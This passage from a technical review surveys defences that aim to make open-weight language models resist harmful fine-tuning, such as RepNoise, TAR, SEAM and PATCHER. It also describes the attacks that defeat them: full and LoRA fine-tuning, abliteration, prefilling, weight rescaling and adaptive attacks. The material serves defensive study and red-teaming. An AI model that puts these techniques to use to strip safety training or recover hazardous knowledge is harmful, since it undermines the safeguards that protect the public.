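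At ten million, the highest multiplier in this test, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the average training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. If the number of steps returned to normal, the locking factor would be about three. That would matter little to someone working with a small model, but for a model as large as Kimi K3, a fourfold increase in size would be a serious expense. Rosati and colleagues conclude that slowing convergence can deter attackers with little skill or money but cannot protect against determined ones.

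### Whether training can produce a lock

SpecDef leaves a recognisable pattern because it follows a formula. A developer might instead use training to search for weights that are hard to train, in the hope that the result has no pattern an attacker could reverse. In the notation of Sakamoto and colleagues, the developer would look for weights θ that

maximise Ω(θ), subject to ℒ(θ) < ℒ(θ₀) + ε

where Ω measures how hard the model is to fine-tune, ℒ is its loss on ordinary tasks and θ₀ is the original set of weights.

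Sakamoto and colleagues call this approach self-defeating. The developer has to use gradients to find weights at which gradients are of little use, and the attacker has access to the same gradients.

They tested the idea on a two-layer ReLU network that recognised handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They trained the network to keep its original outputs and to increase one of two stand-ins for Ω: distance from the original weights, or total curvature. They tried 29 balances between the two goals, at three training speeds. No run reached high values of either stand-in while preserving the outputs, although rescaling the two layers directly produces weights that do both. Restricting the curvature goal to the first layer, or to a random 10 or 50 per cent of the weights, made no difference.

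The experiment shows that gradient descent can miss solutions that are easy to compute with a formula. It is weaker evidence that training can never produce a useful lock, because the network was tiny and neither stand-in directly measures the difficulty of fine-tuning. Sakamoto and colleagues reason that the full problem is unlikely to be easier, but they don't prove it. The developer also has some advantages over the attacker, since it can use far more compute and needs to block only the changes it cares about.

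### Making only some tasks harder

Work on "immunization" has had some success with that narrower aim. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, tried to make a model hard to train on a harmful task but easy to train on others. Their measure is the condition number, the greatest curvature divided by the smallest. For a simple bowl-shaped loss with a condition number of *c*, gradient descent with a suitable fixed step size satisfies

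(distance after *t* steps)² ≤ (1 − 1/*c*)*ᵗ* × (starting distance)²

where distance means how far the weights are from the best ones. With *c* = 10, the right-hand side falls to about 0.00003 of its starting value after 100 steps. With *c* = 1,000, it falls only to 0.90.

Their theory covers a model with two linear parts: a feature extractor that transforms the input, and a classifier that uses the result. The attacker keeps the extractor and trains a new classifier. Suppose the curvatures in two directions are 4 and 1 for the harmful task, and 1 and 4 for a harmless task. Both tasks have a condition number of 4. If the extractor doubles the first feature, it quadruples the curvature in that direction. The harmful task's curvatures become 16 and 1, which raises its condition number to 16, while the harmless task's become 4 and 4, which lowers its condition number to 1.

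This works because the two sets of data vary in different directions. If they varied in exactly the same way, no extractor could slow one task without slowing the other. A developer may therefore find it hard to block a harmful use that closely resembles a legitimate one.

Zheng and colleagues trained extractors with two extra goals, to raise the condition number of a task they designated as harmful and to lower that of another task. On house-price data, the first rose to about 19 times its original value and the second fell to about a twentieth. On MNIST, the method succeeded for all 90 ordered pairs of digits. It also had some effect on image-recognition networks that the theory does not cover. In ResNet18, the condition number for recognising car models rose 2.4-fold, but accuracy on the original task fell from 68.2 to 62.4 per cent. In a vision transformer, the condition number rose nearly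 eightfold and accuracy improved slightly.

The attacker in this setting is much weaker than someone with a full copy of the weights, who could also train the extractor. In the linear case, that person could discard the extractor and train a classifier on the original inputs, which is the baseline Zheng and colleagues use to define immunization.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* that the inequality above limits how slow training can be but does not stop it from being fast. In the two-weight network, for example, rescaling increased the ratio between the two curvatures a trillionfold, yet one small step on the first weight was enough to reach the desired output.

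A defender needs a guarantee that the loss on the harmful task will stay above some minimum after a given number of training steps. Nguyen and colleagues derive such a lower bound for bowl-shaped losses. The bound stays high only if the condition number is large and the gradients are small throughout training. They therefore aim to put the model on a plateau, where the harmful loss is high but nearly flat, so that each step barely lowers it.

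Their method, BECON, repeatedly takes a trial step that would make the model more harmful, then trains the model so that such a step has less effect. It also tries to widen the range of curvatures. To compare the two parts, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems mixed with harmful examples, which made up 20 per cent of the data. A moderation model judged 23.9 per cent of the unprotected model's answers to malicious requests to be harmful. Used alone, widening the range of curvatures reduced this to 20.1 per cent, and weakening the effect of harmful steps reduced it to 10.4 per cent. Using both reduced it to 3.7 per cent.

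They also simulated an outsider who had the weights and trained on harmful examples alone. After five passes through the data, 1 per cent of the model's answers were harmful. The figure rose to 27 per cent after 20 passes and 53 per cent after 100, close to the results for two earlier defences. Faster training had a similar effect. Nguyen and colleagues say that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

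BECON did better at protecting unlearning from a brief attack. After three passes of retraining on hazardous biology, accuracy on the WMDP questions rose from 26 to 51 per cent in an ordinary unlearned model but stayed at 26 per cent in one that also had BECON. In the tests with harmful examples alone, BECON lowered the model's scores on two general benchmarks by about four or five points and made it learn mathematics slightly less well, though the model did better on one news-classification task.

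BECON qualifies the claim that optimising for resistance defeats itself. Training produced weights that resisted a limited amount of harmful fine-tuning while remaining usable for other tasks, but the resistance largely disappeared when the attacker trained for longer.

### What the theorems leave open

Rosati and colleagues sometimes state their conclusion more broadly than their theorems allow. In their main discussion, they say that any method that tries to maximise training time on unsafe tasks is open to their attack. But in their appendix, they accept that their framework does not rule out earlier defences as a class. The singular values they found in those defences were close to those of the unprotected model, so the defences must work in some other way.

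Plateaus are one such possibility, because a loss can be flat without any weight matrix being unusually large. But they may have their own weakness. Rosati and colleagues found that a modest increase in curvature undid several earlier defences that seemed to depend on flat regions.

Theorem 7 is also about unlimited curvature. A developer who only wants to make training 20 times slower might manage it by other means. The theorem's assumptions hold approximately for standard language models, but an unusual architecture might violate them. Theorem 8 proves that an attacker can always shrink the singular values, but the evidence that normal training then resumes comes from experiments on two language models.

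Nor do the theorems cover locks that make each training step more expensive instead of increasing the number of steps, as DLR-Lock does.

SpecDef gives the developer an advantage only because the developer can keep the original weights and train those. An outsider can catch up without them, since the inflated weights contain everything needed to reverse the inflation. The largest gap in these results is that they don't cover a lock that could be removed only with a key missing from the release. Rosati and colleagues suggest looking at hardware attestation, in which a chip proves what software it is running, and functional encryption, in which a key reveals the result of one particular calculation on encrypted data but not the data themselves.

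## Two early defences and their re-examination

*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022), from Stanford University, was the first attempt to train a language model to resist later harmful training. The goal was to make harmful fine-tuning require so many resources that an attacker would do just as well to start from an untrained model. In the method, MLAC, the developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning on a copy of the model, then changes the original weights so that the same fine-tuning would work less well, while also training the model on a task it should still be able to do. Henderson and colleagues tested this on a very small language model that read professional biographies. They wanted it to identify each person's profession but not their gender, and they replaced all pronouns with "they" to make gender harder to guess. Attackers who searched through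 50 training settings did no better with the MLAC model than with an untrained one. A simpler method that left out the simulated fine-tuning had no effect. Henderson and colleagues expected a "back-and-forth" in which attackers would learn to overcome some defences of this kind.

That exchange began two years later, when researchers applied similar ideas to chat models with seven and eight billion weights. The two best-known defences were RepNoise and TAR, and much of the current debate about tamper resistance started with them.

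### RepNoise

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and passes it to the next layer. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, drew on evidence that ordinary safety training leaves the representations of harmful material intact and only routes the model around them. If so, a little fine-tuning can route it back. They tried to destroy the representations instead. (Rosati later led the work on SpecDef.)

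Suppose a layer uses only two numbers, and represents one harmful question as (3, 1) and another as (−2, 4). An attacker can train the model to give a different answer to each. If the layer instead produces random numbers unrelated to the question, the later layers receive no information about which question was asked, so the attacker cannot train them to match each question with its own answer.

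To apply RepNoise, the developer collects harmful questions and pairs each one with a harmful answer and a refusal. Training then minimises

ℓ_stability + α × ℓ_noise − β × ℓ_ascent

The first term is the ordinary loss on safe answers, which keeps the model useful. The second measures how far the representations of harmful answers are from random noise, so lowering it makes those representations noisier. The third is the loss on harmful answers, which training raises because of the minus sign, making those answers less probable. The numbers α and β set how much the second and third terms count.

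The developer has to apply the last two terms at every layer. When Rosati and colleagues left the earliest layers unchanged, the model was as easy to attack as one with no defence.

RepNoise's developers tested it on Llama-2-7B-chat, using a classifier that scored answers for harmfulness from 0 to 1. The ordinary model scored 0.05 before any attack and between 0.72 and 0.74 after fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples. With RepNoise, it scored 0.12 or 0.13 after the same attacks. The defence lowered scores on standard benchmarks by at most two percentage points, and the model could still learn five harmless writing tasks as well as before.

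Rosati and colleagues also reported that faster training or more data could defeat RepNoise, and they warned against treating it as a comprehensive defence. In the main tests, the developer had trained against the same examples that the attacker used, which is the best case for a defender. RepNoise also worked against types of harm that the developer had left out if they came from the same collection of questions, but harmful questions from a different collection could defeat it.

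### TAR

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced TAR ("tampering attack resistance"), a two-stage method that combines noisy representations with simulated attacks.

The first stage, an initial safeguard, is meant to make a model forget hazardous biology by training it to map text on that subject to random representations, much as in RepNoise. On its own, this stage lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on the WMDP biology questions from 70.5 to 27.3 per cent, which is close to guessing, but fine-tuning raised it back to about 60 per cent on average.

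The second stage is meant to make the safeguard last. The developer repeats the following steps 750 times:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker might.
2. At several points along the way, measure how well the safeguard is holding in the copy, and calculate a gradient that would make it hold better.
3. Calculate a second gradient that preserves the original model's performance on ordinary text.
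4. Use both gradients to update the original weights, and discard the copy.

In symbols, the developer looks for weights θ that

minimise λ_TR × E[ℒ_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain × ℒ_retain(θ)

attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and E for the average over the attacks the developer simulates. ℒ_TR is low if the safeguard survives the attack, and ℒ_retain is low if the model still works normally when nobody has attacked it. The two λs set the balance between these goals.

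Calculating the exact gradient for the first term would require tracing how each original weight affects every step of the attack, which takes too much computation for a large model. Tamirisa and colleagues approximate it by calculating the gradient at the attacked copy's weights and applying it to the original weights, as if the attack had shifted the weights by a fixed amount.

Tamirisa and colleagues also had to decide what ℒ_TR should measure. MLAC tries to make the attacker's loss as high as possible. When they tried this, the loss rose sharply in the first few steps of the simulated attack but was low again later. So for hazardous knowledge they maximised entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. With four possible tokens, entropy is 0 when the model is certain of one and reaches its maximum of about 1.39 when each has a probability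 of 0.25. A model that keeps spreading its probability evenly can't assign much to the correct token, so the attacker's loss stays high throughout the run.

### What TAR's developers claimed

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against 28 attackers, each a different combination of training data, method and settings. After the attacks, the biology score averaged 31.3 per cent with TAR and between 57 and 61 per cent with four other unlearning methods. They write in the abstract of this 2024 version that attackers could not remove the safeguards even after "thousands" of training steps. The longest attacks ran for 5,000 steps.

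The version published at the ICLR conference in 2025 makes a smaller claim. The abstract refers to "hundreds" of steps instead of "thousands", and most of the tests ran for 500 steps. This time Tamirisa and colleagues used 26 attackers for biology, and the model's average score after an attack was 35.2 per cent. The defence also lowered the model's score on general-knowledge questions from 67.3 to 54.7 per cent.

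Both versions report that TAR is weak against LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power. The 2024 version states outright that TAR was not robust to it. In the 2025 tests, the two attackers that used LoRA raised the biology score to 68 and 62 per cent, close to the 70.5 per cent of the model with no defence. LoRA was much less effective against the versions of TAR that protected chemistry and cybersecurity, where it raised scores to between 32 and 38 per cent, compared with 46 to 48 per cent for models with no defence.

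Tamirisa and colleagues thought that future work could easily fix such gaps, because they had already fixed one. An attack that combined two kinds of training data had broken early versions of TAR, raising the biology score to 58.7 per cent. After they added a short version of that attack to the simulations, the score rose to only 29.7 per cent. But a developer can make this kind of repair only before releasing the weights.

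### Running the same attacks again

In December 2024 a team from Princeton University and Google, led by Xiangyu Qi and Boyi Wei, published *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which re-examined both defences. Peter Henderson, one of the co-authors, had led the work on MLAC.

Qi and colleagues began by repeating the original tests as closely as possible. For RepNoise, they used the released model with the original code, data and settings. That code always presented the training examples in the same order, so every run gave the same result. They then shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times, using a different random seed to set the order each time. At two of the three training speeds, the most successful of the five runs made the RepNoise model almost as harmful as an attacked model with no defence.

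They then repeated three of the original attacks on TAR, again with five seeds each. The released model started at about 25 per cent on the biology questions. In the original results, two of the attacks had not raised the score and the third had raised it to about 45 per cent. Those figures fell within the range that Qi and colleagues observed, so the original results were real but unrepresentative. The best of the five new runs for each attack reached more than 60 per cent.

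Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed the problem in their 2025 version and explained its cause. A widely used software library had been replacing their chosen seeds with a default, so the test attacks presented examples in orders the model had already been exposed to in the simulated attacks. After they corrected the error, TAR withstood nearly all attackers for 500 steps, but the results at 1,000 steps varied from seed to seed.

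Qi and colleagues' attacks on TAR lasted 1,000 steps, so they do not directly contradict the narrower claim about 500 steps. But 500 steps were enough for the LoRA attackers in the 2025 version.

The choice of training software also mattered. Both groups of developers had written their own programs to run the attacks. When Qi and colleagues switched to a standard program from the company Hugging Face, RepNoise protected no better than having no defence. The attacks on TAR succeeded more consistently, and a small change to the training settings increased their consistency further. Many outsiders would use the standard program, so the original tests had probably underestimated even an attacker who knew nothing about the defence.

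### Damage to the model

Qi and colleagues found that TAR also did far more damage to the model than a successful lock should. They tested the second version of the biology model, which its developers had released to fix a problem in the first. The table shows this version's scores as percentages.

| Test | Original Llama-3-8B-Instruct | TAR, second version |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, multiple choice (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.0 |
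| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 4.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 21.1 |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2 | 32.2 |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3 | 18.8 |

Tamirisa and colleagues had measured the biology model's general ability with multiple-choice questions. A model can do fairly well on those by ranking four letters, even if it can no longer write a coherent answer. The TAR model produced nonsense on many of the other tests. It also became more likely to answer harmful requests on other subjects, perhaps because the new training had undone some of its earlier safety training.

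The two versions also show how hard it is to remove one kind of knowledge without damaging related knowledge. The first version scored about 25 per cent on hazardous biology in the standard test. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama's usual chat format and read the full answers, it scored more than 45 per cent, although nobody had changed its weights. The developers traced this to biology text they had accidentally included in the data meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities. Removing that text fixed the problem, but the second version often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?"

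### An unstable start to training

To find out why some attacks on TAR failed, Qi and colleagues recorded the loss and the gradients during training. In the failed runs, the gradients were very large in the first few steps and the loss jumped. They suspect that these gradients changed the weights so much that the model stopped working properly. When they adjusted the training to keep it stable early on, the jump largely disappeared, the loss fell smoothly towards zero, and the biology score recovered almost every time.

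SpecDef creates this kind of instability by design, whereas in TAR it seems to have emerged from training. Tamirisa and colleagues had seen the same pattern with MLAC's objective and chose entropy partly to avoid it. Qi and colleagues' results suggest they only partly succeeded.

If TAR worked mainly by disrupting the start of training, the hazardous knowledge was probably still in the model. Qi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on data that did not contain that knowledge. Training cannot teach a model facts absent from the examples, so any recovery must draw on knowledge already in the model. When they fine-tuned the TAR model only on text that its developers had chosen as safe to keep, its biology score still largely recovered. The RepNoise model largely recovered its ability to answer harmful questions after training on just 100 harmless examples.

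The RepNoise result is easier to interpret than the TAR result. TAR's "safe" text came from a collection that its developers had filtered for relevance to biology, so the model may have learned something from it that helped with the test.

Rosati and colleagues had reported evidence to the contrary. They trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's representations whether a text was harmful. The classifier was less accurate on the RepNoise model than on the original, and harmful fine-tuning did not make it more accurate. They concluded that RepNoise had removed information. They also reported that RepNoise could withstand fine-tuning on harmless examples of the kinds Qi and colleagues later used.

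The two groups therefore disagree on that last point, but Qi and colleagues' evidence is stronger because they ran each attack five times and measured the results on three sets of harmful questions. The classifier is also a limited test, since it can detect only information stored in a simple enough form. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still lists RepNoise under the elimination of harmful representations, though "suppression" would probably be a better description.

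### Security against the worst case

Qi and colleagues, like Rosati in later work, distinguish preventing accidents from defending against determined attackers. They call the first average-case safety and the second worst-case security, which requires that no attack can remove the safeguard.

An average over many attackers can make a defence look more secure than it is. In the 2025 tests of TAR on biology, the average score after an attack was 35.2 per cent, but six of the 26 attackers raised the score above 50 per cent. Someone who wants the knowledge will use whichever attack works best, and the published results show that LoRA is a good choice. In the 2024 version, only two of the 28 attackers used it, so the most effective method hardly affected the average.

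A defence that fails in the worst case may still be useful. Qi and colleagues accept that RepNoise and TAR may make attacks harder for some attackers, and that better versions may last longer. Suppose one run in five succeeds against a defence, while an attack on the original model succeeds the first time. An attacker who keeps trying will need five runs on average, and so about five times the compute. That could put off someone with little money or patience. The advantage disappears once the attacker learns how to make every run succeed, as Qi and colleagues nearly did with TAR.

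There is also some evidence that TAR prevents accidental damage. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned the biology model on economics, its economics score rose from 59.7 to 64.7 per cent, while its hazardous biology score rose only from 28.1 to 30.1 per cent. A company adapting the model for its customers would therefore be unlikely to restore the hazardous knowledge by mistake. But the company would have to keep hazardous biology out of its training data, because even a small amount might ruin the model's performance.

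Qi and colleagues suggest that developers should claim only as much as they have tested, and compare this to how testers certify safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand 15 minutes of attack by an expert with a limited set of common tools. The rating is useful even though the same expert could open the safe with more time or better tools. A developer could similarly state that a safeguard survives 500 steps of full fine-tuning but does not survive LoRA fine-tuning.

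The comparison also shows why protecting open weights is harder. A safe has to hold only until a guard or the police arrive, but nobody will interrupt an attacker working on their own copy of a model. Resistance that lasts fifteen minutes, or 500 training steps, helps only if attackers are unwilling to continue past that point. Tamirisa and colleagues themselves say that attackers can eventually get around tamper resistance, and recommend it only as a supplement to other measures.

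### Consequences for the equal-powers claim

Qi and colleagues worked as outsiders, with the released weights, public code and ordinary training software, and recovered most of what the two defences were supposed to have removed. This is to be expected if the equal-powers claim is true, because neither defence depends on a secret that the developer keeps.

However, nobody measured whether the teams that developed RepNoise and TAR could have corrected their own locked models more easily than Qi and colleagues could as outsiders. Access to the unlocked originals gave those teams no advantage, since Meta had already published both Llama models.

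The safeguards were also limited to harmful answers and specialist knowledge, which a test can score question by question. A character trait such as honesty affects how a model behaves in almost any conversation, and these results can't show whether it would be easier or harder to train away.

Two failures are also weak evidence about defences in general, especially because TAR's first stage uses much the same idea as RepNoise, so a weakness in one was likely to appear in the other. Later tests have covered a wider range of defences and attacks. Qi and colleagues point to research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. Researchers in that field spent a decade publishing defences that others broke with slight changes to the attack. Qi and colleagues do not argue that durable safeguards are impossible.

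The results also provide little evidence about costs at a larger scale. Repeating an attack five times is easy with a model of seven or eight billion weights, but every failed run would be expensive with a model like Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion. The developer's costs would rise too, because TAR requires hundreds of simulated attacks before release. Tamirisa and colleagues list the computation needed for larger models as an unsolved problem.

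## Tests of many defences against stronger attackers

RepNoise and TAR are two of many defences against harmful fine-tuning. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) compared fifteen defences, twelve of them published since 2025, and tested six against an attacker who simply keeps training.

An attack is useful only if the resulting model is both harmful and capable, and Zloczower and colleagues sort the defences by which of these they try to prevent. Anchoring defences try to stop the model from learning the harmful behaviour. Self-destruction defences let the model learn it but try to ruin the model's general abilities in the process, so that it complies with harmful requests but is too damaged to be much help.

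The fifteen defences also follow four templates, which differ in the loss the developer minimises before release. In the first, the developer trains the model to stay safe under small disturbances:

minimise max ℒ_align(θ + δ) + λ × ℒ_c(θ), where the maximum is over all disturbances δ in a limited set Δ

ℒ_align is low if the model refuses harmful requests and handles ordinary ones well, ℒ_c is the loss on ordinary tasks alone, and λ sets the balance between them. In Vaccine, for example, the developer trains the model to refuse while disturbing its internal representations, so that the refusals survive when harmful fine-tuning shifts those representations.

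The second template removes harmful information from the representations, as in RepNoise. In the third, the developer simulates an attack and penalises a bad outcome:

minimise ℒ_align(θ) + λ × *R*(θ′)

θ′ stands for the weights after the simulated attack and *R* for the penalty. In Booster, the simulated attack is a single harmful training step, and the penalty is the amount by which that step lowers the harmful loss. CTRAP uses the same template for self-destruction. After the simulated step, the developer trains the attacked copy to respond to ordinary conversation with a fixed error token.

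The fourth template is meant to make harmful training damage the model. In SEAM, the developer trains the model until the gradients of the harmful loss and the ordinary loss point in opposite directions. Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradients are (2, 1) for the harmful loss and (−2, −1) for the ordinary loss. An attacker who subtracts a tenth of the harmful gradient moves the weights by (−0.2, −0.1), which lowers the harmful loss by about 0.5 and raises the ordinary loss by the same amount. SDD pursues the same goal by training the model to answer harmful requests with fluent text about something unrelated. An attacker then has to undo that habit, which should also damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

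Zloczower and colleagues argue, plausibly but without proof, that all four templates share a weakness. Each protects against a limited range of changes, and nothing keeps the weights within that range after release. For example, SEAM's two gradients may oppose each other at the released weights but no longer do so a few hundred steps later.

### Training for longer

Zloczower and colleagues applied each of six defences separately to four chat models with seven or eight billion weights. The defences were Vaccine, Booster, CTRAP, SDD, an unlearning method, and VAA, in which the developer disturbs the weights during safety training and concentrates on the examples the model handles worst. They then fine-tuned every model on 9,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs for three passes, at each of three training speeds. This made 72 runs on defended models and 12 on undefended models for comparison.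 They did not tailor the attack to any of the defences.

A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how useful it was for the harmful request. In all 72 runs, the defended model was more harmful at the end than at release, by 0.372 on average. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, at about the same point as in the undefended model.

The count of 72 out of 72 includes any rise at all, and the smallest was 0.022, so the comparison with undefended models is more useful. On Llama-3.1 at the fastest training speed, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model finished at 0.528, so the defences made almost no difference. Vaccine on Llama-2 rose from 0.013 to 0.393, while the model's score on general questions improved.

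VAA on Zephyr, a model derived from Mistral, was the exception. Its harmfulness never exceeded 0.069 at any training speed. But the defence had lowered the model's general score from 0.664 to 0.425 before anyone attacked it, a large loss for users with no harmful purpose.

Some other attacks succeeded only with a loss of the model's general abilities. With CTRAP on Zephyr, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 while the general score fell from 0.574 to 0.501. With VAA on Qwen3, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then dropped to 0.241, while the general score fell from 0.455 to 0.255, about the level of guessing. The attacker in the VAA test would have done better to stop early or try a different attack.

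Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once, with one set of harmful examples, and tested no defence from the second template. They also adapted the unlearning method from removing knowledge to preserving refusals, so its result is weak evidence of how well it works for its original purpose. Training stopped after three passes, and VAA on Zephyr might have failed with more.

### Searching for the best attack

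A real attacker can also try different methods and settings. To allow for this, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, with 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of model and tampering method. Seven kinds were deliberate attacks, and the other two were harmless fine-tuning that might weaken safeguards by accident. For each pairing, the researchers kept the most harmful result, provided the model had lost no more than a tenth of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge and reasoning.

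Without that condition, the search for the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B cut the model's MMLU-Pro score from 59 to 18 per cent, and such a model might be of little practical help to a criminal. Even with the condition, at least one attack on each of the 21 models raised harmfulness above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Five of the 21 were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that the developers of different defences had released themselves, so poor reproduction cannot explain their failure. TAR did best, lowering the worst result by 0.12. But the TAR model scored about 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45 per cent for the original. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format.

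Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences, including Booster, SDD and TAR, on three models each. On two of the models, four of the defences left average harmfulness after a deliberate attack within 0.04 of its level without a defence. Two others lowered the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores almost to chance, and attackers could still make those models harmful.

The defences did better against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2 per cent harmful data. Once Hossain and colleagues had tuned Booster for this attack, it reduced harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. The same tuned defences had little effect against full-strength fine-tuning, where harmfulness was always at least 0.82. They might therefore protect against a few harmful examples that a company includes in its training data by mistake, but not against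 someone who collects such examples on purpose.

Most of the models had eight billion weights or fewer, but a smaller test suggests that size alone does not protect a model. Fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples raised the harmfulness score to 0.86 in a model with 32 billion weights and to 0.93 in one with 70 billion.

### Attacks without training

Most defences assume that the attacker will use gradients. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tests two well-known methods that don't use them. Abliteration removes from the weights a direction in the model's representations that is associated with refusing. In prefilling, the attacker writes the first few words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue.

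Kuo and colleagues applied both to Llama, Qwen and Gemma models that they had protected with SEAM or TAR. They report that the share of harmful requests answered rose from below 10 per cent to between 16 and 96 per cent. Prefilling had little effect on the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, so most of the rise there came from abliteration. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests this model answered in three tests.

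| Test | SEAM, before | SEAM, after abliteration | TAR, before | TAR, after abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 2 | 73 | 5 | 26 |
| AdvBench | 0 | 96 | 4 | 62 |
| HarmBench | 1 | 93 | 29 | 33 |

The TAR model was already above 10 per cent on HarmBench before the attack, so the summary does not hold for that model. The TAR results are also inconsistent. Kuo and colleagues report 77 per cent on HarmBench elsewhere for what they describe as the same search, and 83 per cent on BeaverTails in a later experiment with the same underlying model.

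In these figures, a request also counts as answered if any of 96 edited versions of the model answered it. When Kuo and colleagues picked a single version in advance, SEAM's figures fell to 58, 84 and 8 per cent. With ten versions, they were 70, 96 and 93 per cent. An outsider with the weights can easily make ten copies, so for SEAM, using 96 versions exaggerates the danger only slightly.

SEAM fails against abliteration because it works by making gradients misleading, and abliteration does not follow gradients. Abliteration also adds no knowledge to the model, so the harmful knowledge must already have been in the weights, hidden by the model's refusals. Kuo and colleagues conclude that lasting protection probably requires removing the knowledge itself.

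In the meantime they propose a partial remedy, ART, in which the developer simulates abliteration during training. On Llama-3.1-8B with no other defence, ART reduced abliteration's success rate from 99 to 65 per cent but did nothing against fine-tuning, which still succeeded about 77 per cent of the time. When ART was combined with TAR, abliteration succeeded 67 per cent of the time and fine-tuning 43 per cent.

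### Small departures from the expected attack

In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how far an attacker must depart from what the developer expected. They tested four immunization methods, mostly on models that generate or classify images. One was the condition-number method of Zheng and colleagues. Two others, IMMA and CLAMP, were designed to stop an image generator from learning to imitate a particular artist.

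Li and colleagues measured protection as the percentage by which immunization lowered the attacker's results. A negative number means the immunized model learned the forbidden task better than the original. Against the attack its developer expected, IMMA's protection was between 18 and 24 per cent for five artists. When the attacker used different pictures with different captions and slightly altered the pixels, protection fell to between −2 and 13 per cent. Faster training alone reduced it to 5 per cent or less.

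One attack uses the rescaling trick from the two-weight network. Before fine-tuning the immunized image generators, Li and colleagues rescaled the weights to make the forbidden style easier to learn. For the style of the painter Thomas Kinkade, IMMA's protection fell from 18 to 5 per cent and CLAMP's from 31 to 7. Until training began, the rescaled models produced exactly the same pictures as the released ones, so the protection depended on how the weights represented the model as well as on what the model could do.

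The protection from the condition-number method depended on the training algorithm. Switching from plain gradient descent to Adam reduced it from 36 to 10 per cent on a car-recognition task. This fits Sakamoto and colleagues' earlier finding that Adam could cope with badly scaled matrices.

Li and colleagues then tested two responses by the defender: immunizing models with five different captions instead of one and, separately, matching the attacker's training speed during immunization. Neither restored the protection. Some protection did survive in another test, where CLAMP still lowered the attacker's results by 32 per cent for one artist despite the combined changes to pictures and captions.

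CLAMP also failed on three small language models when the attacker added an optimised string of text to the harmful training requests. The string made fine-tuning more effective on unprotected models too, so the harmful response rates with CLAMP are misleading unless compared with the rates without it. For one of the three models, the rate was 60 per cent with CLAMP and 58 per cent without it.

### Training against stronger simulated attacks

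If defences fail because developers simulate weak attackers, the obvious remedy is to simulate stronger ones. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, a method for doing this.

TAR needs a new simulated attack for every update, which makes longer simulations very expensive. In PATCHER, the developer runs one attack of 300 steps and records how far it moved the weights. Suppose a model has two weights, (1, 4), and the attack moves them to (3, 3). The displacement, δ, is (2, −1). The developer then trains the original model to minimise

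α × ℒ(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × ℒ(θ)

where ℒ is the loss on safe answers and α is one half. The model therefore has to give safe answers both as it is and with (2, −1) added to its weights. The developer reuses the same displacement for 1,000 updates before simulating a new attack, and repeats the whole cycle 15 times. This took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, or 1.55 times if the attacks and updates ran in parallel.

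In the main test, the attacker trained all the weights of a 1.5-billion-weight model for 2,000 steps on a mixture of 200 harmful examples and 800 mathematics problems. Afterwards, the PATCHER model answered 18.2 per cent of the harmful requests in AdvBench, compared with 56.0 per cent for a model with ordinary safety training. On two other sets of requests, the figures were 18.1 against 38.8 per cent and 26.5 against 58.6 per cent. Vaccine, Booster and TAR almost always did worse than ordinary safety training in this test. PATCHER still did better than ordinary safety training when the attacker trained for more steps on the same data, a better result than one would expect from Zloczower and colleagues' argument.

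PATCHER's benefit was smaller in other conditions. On Llama-3-8B, the PATCHER model still answered 56.4 per cent of the AdvBench requests after an attack. When the harmful examples came from a collection unlike the one used in the simulations, the smaller model answered 71.4 per cent with PATCHER and 76.1 per cent with ordinary safety training. Larger sets of training data also weakened the defence.

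PATCHER's developers went further than most by testing adaptive attacks, which an attacker chooses after studying the defence. They varied the training settings, the loss, the order of the data and the type of fine-tuning. The model resisted several of these attacks, but a different optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) raised the overall attack success rate from about 21 to 44.9 per cent. Training the model to prefer harmful answers to refusals raised it above 40 per cent, and using a faster form of LoRA raised it above 60 per cent. The developers acknowledge these weaknesses and suggest adding more kinds of attack to the simulations.

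PATCHER also made some legitimate fine-tuning less effective. With slow LoRA training, the model scored at most 20.0 per cent on a mathematics test, compared with 29.6 per cent after full fine-tuning.

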